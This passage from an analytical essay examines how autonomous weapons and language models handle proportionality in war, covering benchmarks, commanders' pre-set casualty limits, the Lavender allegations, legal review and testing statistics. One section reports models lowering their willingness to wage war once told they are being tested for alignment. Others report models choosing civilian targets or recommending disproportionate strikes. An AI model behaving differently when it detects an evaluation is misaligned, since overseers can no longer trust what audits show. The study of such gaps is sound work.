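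The benchmark also gave each dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure, averaged from three historical attacks. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths, on a railway station as 30 and on a hospital as 210. The average per strike rose from 16.5 deaths in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a model that behaves acceptably in a single exchange may do worse as a crisis goes on.

These figures do not measure proportionality. The benchmark did not measure military advantage, and it gave no casualty figure for strikes on military targets, so bombing an air base in the middle of a city counted as harmless. The paper acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression and that there was no human baseline. Without one, it is unclear whether officers playing the same game would have done better or worse. The three models are now old, so their scores do not describe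 what armed forces could buy today.

### Tests from 2026

In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 21 mostly older models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military rules. In one question, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians for a "significant" military advantage, and the model must choose the main constraint on the attack. The correct answer restates the proportionality rule and the duty to take feasible precautions, so a model can choose it without judging whether 15 deaths are excessive. High scores evidently did not ensure that a model would apply the rules. GPT-4o had one of the two highest averages, 95.4%, but in the simulated crises it had chosen civilian targets in about a third of its runs.

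*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the judgement itself. Its 136 anonymised scenarios are based on real conflicts since 1945, and many require a decision about human shields, protected buildings or proportionality. The researchers ran nine models in January and February 2026 and measured how often the models' recommendations complied with the law. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 92.0% of cases, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.0%. Three small models that can run on a laptop complied in 31% to 38.5%.

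Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38% of the total. This share covers all nine models together, so it doesn't show how often the best of them recommended an excessive attack. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by 2.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Compressing the small models to run faster lowered compliance much more, from 31.0% to 7.5% in the weakest model. This matters for drones that have to carry their own computers.

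The models also performed poorly when information was missing. When Li and colleagues removed 60% of the sentences from each scenario, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's military decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the details about nearby civilians were missing but troop numbers remained, models often compared only the sizes of the two forces. A commander who receives such a recommendation may not notice that it doesn't account for civilians.

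Three military lawyers wrote checklists for scoring proportionality, which compared expected harm with military advantage on the basis of past cases. Three language models then acted as judges and applied the checklists. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also the highest scorers, although a majority vote limited the influence of any one judge. On a sample of 27 scenarios, model judges agreed with human experts 88.9% of the time on average with the checklists and 71.1% without the checklists.

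The result therefore depended heavily on the checklists. Courts have decided so few cases on excessive harm alone that the lawyers probably had to supply part of the standard themselves. Officers and academics disagree widely about such limits, and a different panel might have failed some of the recommendations that this one passed. The compliance score of 92% measures agreement with these lawyers' checklists, which is useful to know, but it doesn't measure how often the model got proportionality right.

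### Measuring a model's priorities

An auditor could instead try to measure how much weight a model gives to civilian deaths. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* measured this for decisions to start a war, in newer models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated its willingness to go to war under all 32 combinations of five forecasts, such as high or low civilian casualties and a high or low chance of success. Comparing the ratings shows how much each forecast affects a model's willingness. The chance of success had the largest effect of the five forecasts in 17 of the 20 models.

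The experiment then added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Civilian casualties became the most important factor for 12 models, mainly because success and public support lost influence. On average, the models gave civilian casualties little or no extra weight. An auditor who announces a test may therefore measure priorities that the model does not apply in use.

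The same method could work for single strikes. Auditors would have to replace "high" and "low" with numbers of deaths, because otherwise they could learn that casualties affect a model's decisions without learning how many deaths would rule out a strike.

The language of the request can matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which asked models about using nuclear weapons when their side was already winning, reports that Claude Sonnet never launched in French or Japanese. Its French answers mostly called a launch disproportionate, while half of its Japanese answers appealed to the human cost. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 13% of the Japanese runs, and its explanations for holding back mentioned only that conventional forces would be enough, not victims or morality. An auditor who reads explanations in only one language could misjudge what restrains the model in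 another.

### Finding the value judgement

Suppose each kind of system has approved the strike on the launcher, with four expected deaths, and an auditor wants to know who decided that four were acceptable.

With the governor, the auditor can look up the necessity level, the damage category and the table cell that permitted the attack. The auditor can then question the officer who set the level at 3, the engineers who classed four deaths as medium, and the staff who approved medium damage at that level, although their reasons may be poor.

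With the ratio, the auditor can read *p* and the two scores, but a score learned from hundreds of annotators cannot be traced to any one person. If the developers kept the annotations, the auditor could test whether one group's judgements, such as those of the American officers, made the difference by retraining the scoring program without them and seeing whether the strike still passes. Without those records, the auditor could not explain the numbers in the legal test, even though the test itself is explicit.

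A language model has no such number for an auditor to look up. The auditor can instead raise the expected deaths one at a time until the recommendation changes, and repeat this for other targets. This would produce a set of limits like Judge A's, though they might change with the wording or with any sign of a test. This procedure also wouldn't show where the limits came from, which may be military history, the developers' safety training or a phrase in the commander's request.

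Combining the designs can make a value judgement harder to find. An engineer might use a language model to read intelligence reports and set the necessity level for the governor's table. The log would still show a 3 and the table would permit medium damage, but no officer would have chosen the 3. The auditor would have to rerun the model on varied reports to find out what had produced that number.

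## Commanders who set the judgement in advance

An officer could instead decide, before the drone takes off, how many civilian deaths the launcher's destruction could justify. The drone would then only have to estimate the harm and compare it with her limit. Zając favours this approach because he thinks no machine short of human-level intelligence could judge whether harm is excessive. He thinks people can often make that judgement for the weapon in advance, sometimes hours or even days before a strike.

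### Places without civilians

A commander can most easily settle the judgement in advance by sending the weapon where there is no civilian harm to weigh. Proportionality matters only if civilians or their property are near the target and precautions cannot remove the danger to them. Zając expects such cases to be rare in the air and at sea, and in many deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Elsewhere, a commander could restrict the weapon to an area and a period in which she expects no civilians.

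The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso objected that weapons confined in this way would be pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that they would still transform air and naval warfare, and that the same jet could fly autonomously over open sea and carry a pilot over a city. He adds that autonomous weapons can take precautions that would be too dangerous for soldiers, such as letting the enemy shoot first.

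Armed forces already work in roughly this way. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, reports that most autonomous weapons attack objects such as missiles, radars and warships in places where civilians are absent or kept out, and that an operator can nearly always intervene. Landmines, which the ICRC counts as rudimentary autonomous weapons, are the main exception. The paper also warns that armed forces are starting to use autonomous weapons against a wider range of targets and in more kinds of places.

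In the running example, this restriction would stop the drone from attacking beside the apartment block whenever someone might be home. The residents would be safe from the drone, but the launcher could keep firing at the town.

### A limit for one target

Zając's next proposal allows some civilian harm. A commander picks a specific target, decides how much civilian harm destroying it would justify, and sends a weapon that attacks only if it estimates that the harm will stay within that limit. Senior officers are often the best people to make this judgement because they know the wider plan better than the pilot does. Pilots already fly strikes under limits that someone else has set, and Zając sees no moral difference in replacing the pilot with a machine.

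He even sees an advantage in using software, because a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead may lower the estimate to fit the limit, and software has no such motive. But the officer who sets the limit may want the strike just as much.

The ICRC does not treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that somebody has already chosen. A drone sent to one known launcher might therefore fall outside the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, even though the drone's estimate determines whether the attack goes ahead.

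The judgement also goes out of date, and Zając says the nature of the target determines its "expiry date". A railway link that supplies the enemy will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour.

### A price tag for each type of equipment

Commanders cannot set individual limits on civilian deaths for targets, such as launchers, that nobody has found yet. For these targets, Zając proposes a "price tag". Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept for destroying a tank, an artillery piece or an air-defence vehicle in a particular sector. An autonomous weapon would then search the sector and apply these limits to the targets it found.

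Zając justifies this on the grounds that such equipment is nearly always valuable. Losing any tank weakens an army. A particular tank may be worth more, for example because it blocks the only road, but the weapon would not count the extra value. He concludes that the weapon would usually attack more cautiously than a person would.

In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), who both taught at the US Naval War College, had already made a legal case for a similar scheme. They suggested that a limit of one civilian death for an attack on a tank would generally be reasonable in intense fighting. Because military advantage depends so much on context, they said that the limit must be either very low or adjustable. An operator might change it by radio, or the weapon might raise it when it found several tanks together or a tank heading towards the front. If the war had reached a stage at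 which destroying a tank justified no civilian deaths, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed limit.

Their broader argument rests on the duty in Article 57 to choose the least harmful means. If a crewed aircraft could do the same job with less civilian harm, and without more risk to the crew or the mission, using the autonomous weapon would be unlawful. But if the autonomous weapon is more precise, a complete ban would leave the attacker free to use the more harmful aircraft. This is a good argument against banning every such weapon, but it doesn't help a commander decide how much civilian harm destroying a tank would justify.

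Critics have attacked the idea of a price from several directions, and Zając answers each of them:

- **The value depends on the moment.** Markus Wagner, a legal scholar, wrote that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar will be worth at a particular moment. Zając agrees if "in advance" means before the war, but not if it means an hour before the attack. Otherwise nobody could lawfully fire artillery or torpedoes, which also take time to arrive. This reply works for delays of minutes or hours. It gives less support to a price that stands for several days.
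- **Nobody can price a factory in lives.** This objection comes from the lawyer Louise Doswald-Beck. Zając accepts that nobody could defend a figure as exact as 241. He thinks reasonable people would still agree that 100 civilian deaths are too many for a tank in nearly all cases, and that one usually is not. Between those extremes, the officers whom Statman and colleagues questioned differed widely. A price near the bottom of the range is much easier to defend than one in the middle.
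- **A single number ignores who would be harmed.** Amoroso thinks that some civilians, such as children, deserve extra weight. Zając rejects any ranking of civilian lives, because it could encourage attackers to treat the others as acceptable targets.
- **Applying a formula is inhuman.** Zając points to medical triage and to the distribution of Covid vaccines, where few people would have preferred a local doctor's intuition to a carefully designed rule. But those rules share out help among people whom the authorities are trying to save. The residents of the apartment block get nothing from the price tag, and its authors are on the other side of the war.

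Setting a limit on civilian deaths for each type of target does not make a weapon cautious when a particular target is worth less than usual. Zając concedes that a weapon may not recognise broken or abandoned equipment, and asks commanders to take account of how often this happens. Lowering the limit to match the average value of the targets would not be enough. If the limit for a launcher is four deaths and one launcher in four is a wreck, the lowered limit is three, and the weapon could still kill three people to hit a wreck. It needs either a way to recognise wrecks or a limit of zero for launchers.

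A limit on civilian deaths per strike doesn't limit the total either. If the limit is four, a drone could kill 200 civilians in strikes on 50 launchers without once exceeding it.

### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive for commanders, equivalent to the advance care directive in which a patient records the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. It is meant for systems that people cannot supervise properly from moment to moment because the systems act too quickly, act so slowly that an operator's attention drifts, or are too numerous to supervise at once.

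Before signing the directive, the commander would have to work with the system during its development, in exercises and in simulations that run at a speed people can follow. Engineers would slow down the simulation of a cyber-defence system that reacts in milliseconds and speed up that of an undersea patrol in which almost nothing happens. They would run a swarm through many different situations and show her the range of results. Reviewers could later compare what the system did with what the directive allowed. Devitt leaves the legal and operational limits in a directive to be worked out for each deployment.

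Preparing the document may be more useful than the document itself, because a commander who has watched the drone encounter returning families in 200 simulations understands the effects of a limit of ten much better than one who has only entered the number.

The medical analogy is weaker on authority, because patients decide about their own bodies and the commander decides about residents who have not consented. A care directive also takes effect when the patient can no longer decide, but the commander may be awake, in radio contact and better informed than when she signed. In that case, her new judgement should replace the old one.

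### A strike approved at noon

Suppose at noon the apartment block is empty and the launcher is loaded and aimed at the town. The commander shares Judge B's limits, so she would accept up to ten deaths to destroy a launcher that is about to fire and none to destroy a broken one with no rockets. She sets the cap at ten and sends a drone to search the district until evening. At two o'clock eight residents come home. At three the launcher fires its last rocket, and its axle breaks when the crew tries to drive away.

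The drone might reach the launcher at half past two or at half past three. The table shows what the drone would do under different limits set at noon, assuming it can detect and count the residents.

| Limit set at noon | At 2.30 (eight at home, launcher ready) | At 3.30 (eight at home, launcher useless) |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers only | Strikes | Strikes |
| This district only | Strikes | Strikes |
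| No more than ten deaths | Strikes | Strikes |
| No deaths | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| Approval ends at two | Holds fire | Holds fire |
| *What the commander would decide* | *Strike* | *Hold fire* |

None of the limits leads to both of the decisions the commander would make. At half past three, the program allows the drone to kill eight people to hit a wreck. This is not a malfunction, because eight is below the cap of ten. The cap expresses her noon assessment of the launcher's value as a number of lives, so the program can account for a change in the expected harm but not for a change in the launcher's value.

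A judgement set in advance takes account of the harm at the time of attack only if the drone checks for civilians then. If 12 residents had come home after noon, a drone that could count them would have held fire both times, but one that relied on the noon estimate of zero deaths would have attacked.

The limits on target type and area do not help, because the broken launcher still counts as a launcher and has not moved. A rule against attacking anywhere near housing would have protected the residents, but it would also have prevented a strike at noon, when nobody was at home. The cap of zero does better, but it stops the drone from attacking the launcher between two and three, when the launcher can still fire on the town.

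The commander could add a condition on the launcher's value, such as "ten deaths while it has rockets, none afterwards". Zając quotes a similar suggestion from the lawyer Maziar Homayounnejad, that programmers could build in known or expected changes on the battlefield, such as the number of other targets already destroyed. A drone that had seen the launcher fire its last rocket would then hold fire at half past three. But this works only for changes that somebody foresaw at noon and that the drone can detect, which would exclude, for example, an enemy agreement to surrender at sunset.

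### When the approval should lapse

The commander did not know at noon that two o'clock would matter, so she needs another way to decide when her approval expires. Zając would limit the weapon to about the time a pilot takes to attack after receiving instructions, which is usually hours and perhaps a day. It would be better to start from how quickly the facts behind the judgement could change.

Some changes follow a timetable. If a curfew in the district ends at two, anyone can foresee that people will go home then, and an approval based on an empty building should end at two as well. For less predictable changes the commander needs a rough probability. Suppose she thinks that there is a 10% chance each hour that the launcher will lose its value, because it breaks down or runs out of rockets. The chance that it is still worth attacking is then:

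*0.9 to the power of the number of hours since approval*

The chance that the commander's judgement still holds is 90% after one hour, 81% after two and 73% after three. If she will accept at most a one-in-five chance that it is out of date, her approval should expire after two hours. The 10% hourly chance of a change would be little more than a guess, but writing it down lets someone else question it. She should accept less risk beside a full apartment block, where an outdated approval could kill people for no military gain, than in an empty desert, where it would only waste a missile.

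The commander also has to decide what the drone does if she loses contact with it. One design lets it continue unless it receives an order to stop. If she learns at three that the launcher is useless but the enemy is jamming her radio, that drone attacks anyway. Another design requires a fresh signal, perhaps every 20 minutes, and holds fire without one, so it would stop by 3.20 at the latest. But an enemy could then disarm it by jamming, which Schmitt and Thurnher give as a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons. The 2012 US directive that they cite takes a middle course. Somebody must still choose a period that matches the commander's intentions, and a weapon that can't complete its attacks within that period must stop or ask an operator for further instructions.

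Zając argues that a drone acting on outdated instructions is no different from a pilot or submarine crew who cannot be reached. That is fair when the new fact is a ceasefire signed an hour ago in another country. The comparison is less convincing at half past three, when the relevant facts are visible at the target. A pilot above the block might notice the launcher's broken axle and the children in the yard, and Article 57 would then require her to call off the attack. A drone that recognises only the shape of a launcher would detect neither, and the commander knew of that limitation when she chose to send it.

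### The duties of the person who launches

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* holds that the rules on distinction and proportionality impose duties on persons, not weapons. On this view, the question is whether the person who used a drone complied with the law, so nobody has to show that the drone can judge whether harm is excessive. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise consider people fully responsible for launching the weapon in a particular place, for the limits they program into it, and for any later changes to those limits.

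The ICRC agrees that the duties fall on people, but draws a much more demanding conclusion. It holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, though machines may carry out technical tasks. Because no human decision follows activation, the ICRC treats each attack as beginning when somebody activates the weapon. At that moment, the user must be able to judge every strike the weapon might make, whatever triggers it, anywhere in its area and at any time during its mission. She must also allow for all relevant and reasonably foreseeable changes.

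The commander at noon would have to consider every launcher in the district, beside every building where it might park, at every hour until evening. Nobody could do that for a large city and a long mission. The ICRC concludes that the judgement is possible only within strict limits on the weapon and the place where it operates.

Three other points in its paper bear directly on pre-set judgements:

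- Instructions issued before an attack are not enough to satisfy the duty of precaution, because the duty to call off an unlawful attack continues.
- Choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. If a crewed aircraft would have allowed time to warn the residents, the law may require the aircraft.
- An attacker may assess the advantage of several strikes together only if they belong to one attack, as when drones hunt the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification. A price tag based on gradually wearing down the enemy might therefore overstate the advantage of hitting one isolated tank.

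The ICRC also wants a treaty that goes beyond existing rules. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. The remaining weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The treaty would also limit duration, area and the number of attacks, and require that people be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible.

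For weapons that find their own targets, this would leave only Zając's first proposal, which is limited to places without civilians. The launcher is military by nature, but the drone could not be used against it because there is an apartment block next to it. Restricting targets to objects that are military by nature addresses the danger that an object's use will change, as when a bus that carries troops in the morning carries families in the afternoon. The restriction would not account for the change at three o'clock, when the launcher was still military by nature but destroying it was no longer worth anyone's life.

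### What states have agreed

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. A July 2026 draft from the treaty's expert group included several of these ideas. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects the user could not anticipate and limit as the law requires. It called for human judgement and control, with specific measures to implement them, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions. But it did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped an earlier provision that limited targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked states to add the ban and restore the limit, but called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating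 a treaty.

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. The report sets out elements of a possible instrument but does not decide what kind it should be. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the text did not fully reflect states' progress but was a good enough foundation for negotiations.

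The agreed description of an autonomous weapon leaves room for dispute. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and lethally engage a target without a human operator intervening. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a network, one sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and a third component may attack, and these roles can change from moment to moment. A commander who approves limits for "the weapon" may then be unsure which components those limits cover.

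The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist reports that the convention works by consensus and that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it.

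The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Until then, commanders have no agreed international rule on how long an approval may last or whether they may use a preset value for civilian harm where civilians are present.

### Approving what a machine proposes

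A commander can also hand over much of the judgement without launching an autonomous weapon, by approving targets that software proposes. The ICRC's position paper does not address these decision-support systems, and the expert group's description covers only systems that operate without human intervention. A person who approves a target just before the strike has a chance to catch changes that pre-set limits miss, depending on what she can see and how long she looks.

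The best-known allegations concern a system called Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to two of the officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the early weeks of the war, and on several occasions authorised more than 100 for a senior commander.

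The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal requirements. It also said it assesses proportionality for each strike and does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm.

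The public cannot check either account against the targeting records. A list of names can influence an officer's decisions whether or not the software behind it counts as artificial intelligence, so calling Lavender a database does not resolve the dispute. The testimony of six anonymous officers also cannot establish how most strikes were approved.

If the officers' description is accurate, their approval added little scrutiny. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours. Checking that the target was a man would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a man flagged because he shared a militant's name.

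The alleged caps work like the price tags Zając proposed for military hardware, but they are set by the target's rank instead of the type of equipment. A sensor can often recognise hardware by its shape, whereas a militant at home looks like anyone else. With an error rate of 10%, about one strike in ten would be aimed at someone who was not a militant, and the cap would still permit 15 or 20 other deaths. Setting the cap in advance means assuming the military advantage that the officer is supposed to verify.

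In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked volunteers to tell enemies from civilians in briefly shown images and decide whether to attack. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually changed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. Trained officers might do better than these volunteers did in a simulation, but they would also have more work and less time.

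In *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard* (2023), the legal scholar Taylor Woodcock argues that software which recommends a verdict on proportionality is unfit for the purpose because it does not reach the verdict by legal reasoning. She argues that even software that only supplies intelligence can shape how commanders reason, as well as lead them to trust a wrong answer, because its biases and gaps are hard for them to see.

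This could happen with the launcher. At half past three, a screen might read "Launcher. Expected deaths: 8. Limit: 10. Within limit." All of this would be true, but the commander might check only whether eight is less than ten, when the law requires her to judge whether eight deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage of destroying this launcher now. She would be more likely to make that judgement if the screen also showed when someone last confirmed that the launcher could fire, and if she had to write down what destroying it would achieve before she saw the estimate.

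## Legal review and testing before a weapon is used

An army should learn what that screen omits before its officers rely on it, while the makers can still change it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires this kind of examination, called a legal review. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only proposes targets counts as a means of warfare.

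### What an ordinary review covers

More than 170 states have this duty as parties to the Protocol. The United States is not a party, but it has reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s, and the ICRC considers reviews critical for every state. Published counts have usually found only about 20 states with a regular procedure, though others may conduct reviews without announcing them. A state that buys weapons abroad still has to review them, because the article covers acquisition as well as development.

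The reviewer is usually a government or military lawyer. She typically receives a description of the weapon's technical design, intended targets and use, along with test results on its accuracy and the injuries it causes. She checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one bans blinding lasers, and whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering. She also checks whether it is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. She may approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with restrictions, such as a rule against using it in towns.

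States rarely publish these reviews, because Article 36 does not require it and a review describes weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. The United States has released a few, including a 1997 review of the combat shotgun, but no state appears to have published one for a weapon whose software weighs civilian harm. Secrecy matters more for such a weapon because, while outsiders can measure how a shotgun's pellets spread, only the manufacturer and the army hold the software and training data that determine how a drone behaves.

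### When the weapon does part of the judging

A review of an ordinary bomb can leave proportionality to the commander, because the same bomb may be lawful against a launcher in an empty field and unlawful against one beside a full apartment block. The reviewer only has to establish that the bomb can be used lawfully in the circumstances the army intends it for.

Suppose two drones carry identical warheads. One flies to coordinates a commander has entered. The other searches a district until evening, counts the people near each launcher it finds, and attacks if the count is ten or fewer. A reviewer who asked only whether each drone could be used lawfully would approve both, since either could hit a launcher in a desert. But the searching drone will apply the commander's limit in places she has not seen, and if it miscounts, nobody will correct the error before it attacks.

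Damian Copeland, an Australian military lawyer, has proposed a functional approach to this problem. The reviewer starts from what the weapon does and identifies each function that international law regulates. She then asks whether the weapon and the people using it can together perform that function lawfully. For the searching drone, her list might look like this:

| Function | Legal question | Evidence the reviewer needs |
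|---|---|---|
| Recognising a launcher | Is the target a military objective? | Error rates for launchers, trucks and wrecks |
| Counting people nearby | What harm should the attacker expect? | Counts compared with known numbers, indoors and outdoors |
| Setting the limit | What harm would be excessive? | Confirmation that a commander sets it, knowing what the drone can't detect |
| Applying the limit | Does the drone obey the commander? | The code, and tests with counts just above and below the limit |
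| Breaking off an attack | Has the target or the expected harm changed? | Tests in which children appear after the drone has begun its dive |

The list should also include tests of what the drone is aiming at, such as comparing its attacks when the residents are home with its attacks when they are away.

Under Copeland's approach, the reviewer has to find out where each function works and restrict the weapon to those conditions. If the drone's heat camera counts people reliably in the open but not in basements, she can approve it for open ground and require a human estimate wherever there are buildings. She does not have to review every future attack, which no lawyer could do. Article 36 also supports this approach, because it requires the review to consider every applicable rule of international law, including those on proportionality and precautions.

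### How predictable is predictable enough?

The ICRC holds that a reviewer can approve an autonomous weapon only if she can understand, predict and explain how it will operate in its normal or expected use. It considers using a weapon without that knowledge equivalent to firing blind. It lists several steps that must work in sequence: the target profile must describe only military objectives, the sensor must detect the right features, the software must process them correctly, and the strike must hit what the software selected. If four such steps each work 99% of the time, independently of one another, the whole sequence works only about 96% of the time (0.99⁴).

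The ICRC's position is strictest on learning systems and complex swarms. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and notes that a swarm's behaviour may be knowable only as a set of probabilities. A gun's scatter is also probabilistic, so that can't be the whole objection. But the gun's scatter will be much the same next month, while a swarm may behave differently as soon as the enemy or the terrain changes.

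Defenders of autonomous weapons also give great weight to evidence from testing. Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014), in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reject a ban and propose regulating development, deployment and use in three tiers under existing law. They argue that automation can protect civilians by shortening the time between identifying a target and attacking it, which leaves the target less time to move and civilians less time to approach. They think the choice will largely depend on whether such systems work, and how well. That standard is fair, but applying it requires someone to establish how well the systems work.

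### How many trials are enough

Engineers might show the drone 300 civilian trucks, picked at random from the conditions in which the army will use it. Suppose it attacks none of them. Its true failure rate could still be about 1%, since a drone that attacks one truck in a hundred has a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a mistake (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians would call 1% the upper bound at 95% confidence. The general formula is:

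*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Here *n* is the number of trials without a failure and *p* is the bound, which is roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes ten times as many trials, and a single mistake increases the number needed. One mistake in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%, and a tester who has seen one mistake needs roughly 4,700 trials in total to show an error rate below 0.1%.

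To judge whether a failure rate of 0.1% is low enough, a reviewer also needs to know how many civilian trucks the drone is expected to encounter. In a district with 10,000 civilian trucks and 20 launchers, a drone that recognises every launcher and mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher would attack 20 launchers and 10 trucks, so a third of its attacks would hit civilian vehicles. At a failure rate of 1%, it would attack 100 trucks, and five in six of its attacks would be mistakes.

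The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If 3,000 images come from 30 flights on the same sunny afternoon, they are mostly repeats, and the evidence may be closer to 30 trials than to 3,000. A bound for the whole test also does not apply to each condition within it. If 30 of the 3,000 trucks appeared in fog, the tester has shown only that the failure rate in fog is probably below 9.5%.

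Manufacturers can weaken the evidence without cheating. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its software on separate samples of 300 trucks, and each version wrongly attacks 1% of trucks on average. There is about a 63% chance that at least one version will make no mistakes in its test. If the company submits that version and its score, the reviewer will think the drone is safer than it is. She should ask how many versions the company tried, and test the chosen one on trucks that its developers have never seen.

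A simulator can generate three million trucks overnight, but the resulting bound applies only to the drone's performance in simulation. Engineers still have to compare the simulated results with real flights, and the number of real flights limits how confident they can be in that comparison.

Despite these difficulties, such tests can provide better evidence about a program than an army has about its pilots. A pilot shown 3,000 trucks would tire or learn during the test. Engineers can run a fixed program through all 3,000, and copies in other drones will behave the same way if their sensors and hardware match.

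### Testing a judgement without an answer sheet

This method suits target recognition because the testers parked the vehicles themselves and know which ones were trucks. Nobody can say with the same certainty whether a drone's software was right to classify eight deaths as acceptable, because experienced officers disagree so widely about such judgments.

Testers can still use cases on which nearly everyone agrees. For example, they could present the drone with broken launchers beside full apartment blocks, which no reasonable commander would attack, and count any attack as a failure. If the drone made no attacks in 300 such cases, they could conclude that it probably makes gross errors in fewer than 1% of similar cases. They could not conclude anything about how it handles disputed cases, such as a launcher that is about to fire beside a building with eight people at home.

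The reviewer can make more progress by testing the functions separately. Trials can measure how accurately the drone counts people, and an engineer can check the code that compares the count with the commander's limit. A drone that applies a commander's limit is therefore much easier to review than one that must itself assess whether the harm is excessive.

Even the target-recognition figures are less dependable when an enemy can exploit the drone's errors. Suppose the drone mistakes a truck for a launcher only when long pipes lie on the truck's roof at a certain angle, which happens with one truck in 5,000. There is a 55% chance that 3,000 random trials will miss this fault. If the enemy discovers it, he can load pipes this way onto every truck in the district to make the army waste its missiles, and the failure rate could rise from 0.02% to nearly 100%. The ICRC says more generally that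 hacking, deception and other countermeasures make autonomous weapons less reliable in war than in peacetime.

Testers can respond by hiring people to try to fool the drone. These teams may find a trick like the pipes when random sampling would not, so a review without such an exercise is hard to defend. But the teams produce a list of tricks that worked, and nobody can use that list to calculate the probability that the enemy will find another.

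The enemy has more to manipulate when a drone must assess proportionality. They can move families into a building after the drone has counted its occupants, or repair the outside of a wrecked launcher so that it looks ready to fire. A test sample drawn from last month's fighting may no longer represent what the drone will encounter.

### Measuring ethical difficulty

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has tried to address the shortage of suitable tests with a programme called ASIMOV. According to DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*, the programme aims to develop benchmarks for the ethical difficulty of a military situation and the readiness of an autonomous system to act in it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* notes that the programme does not build autonomous systems.

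In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values into parts, devise evaluation methods and ways to quantify the results, and build a prototype testing system. The researchers are to use generative models to produce many variations of a scenario, with increasing ethical difficulty. A series for the launcher might begin with an empty field, then add a house, then fog, then a family who may or may not be at home. A separate group advises on ethical, legal and social questions.

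DARPA announced seven contracts in December 2024, each for a different approach. One went to a team from Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). Two years after the announcement, no finished benchmark or scores for a weapon appear to be public.

A measure of difficulty could still improve on a simple pass rate. Suppose a drone makes mistakes in 1% of 2,900 easy scenes and 30% of 100 hard ones. A reviewer might accept its overall error rate of about 2%, even though the rate would be much higher in a city where most scenes are hard. If the results were sorted by difficulty, the reviewer could approve the drone for easy scenes only.

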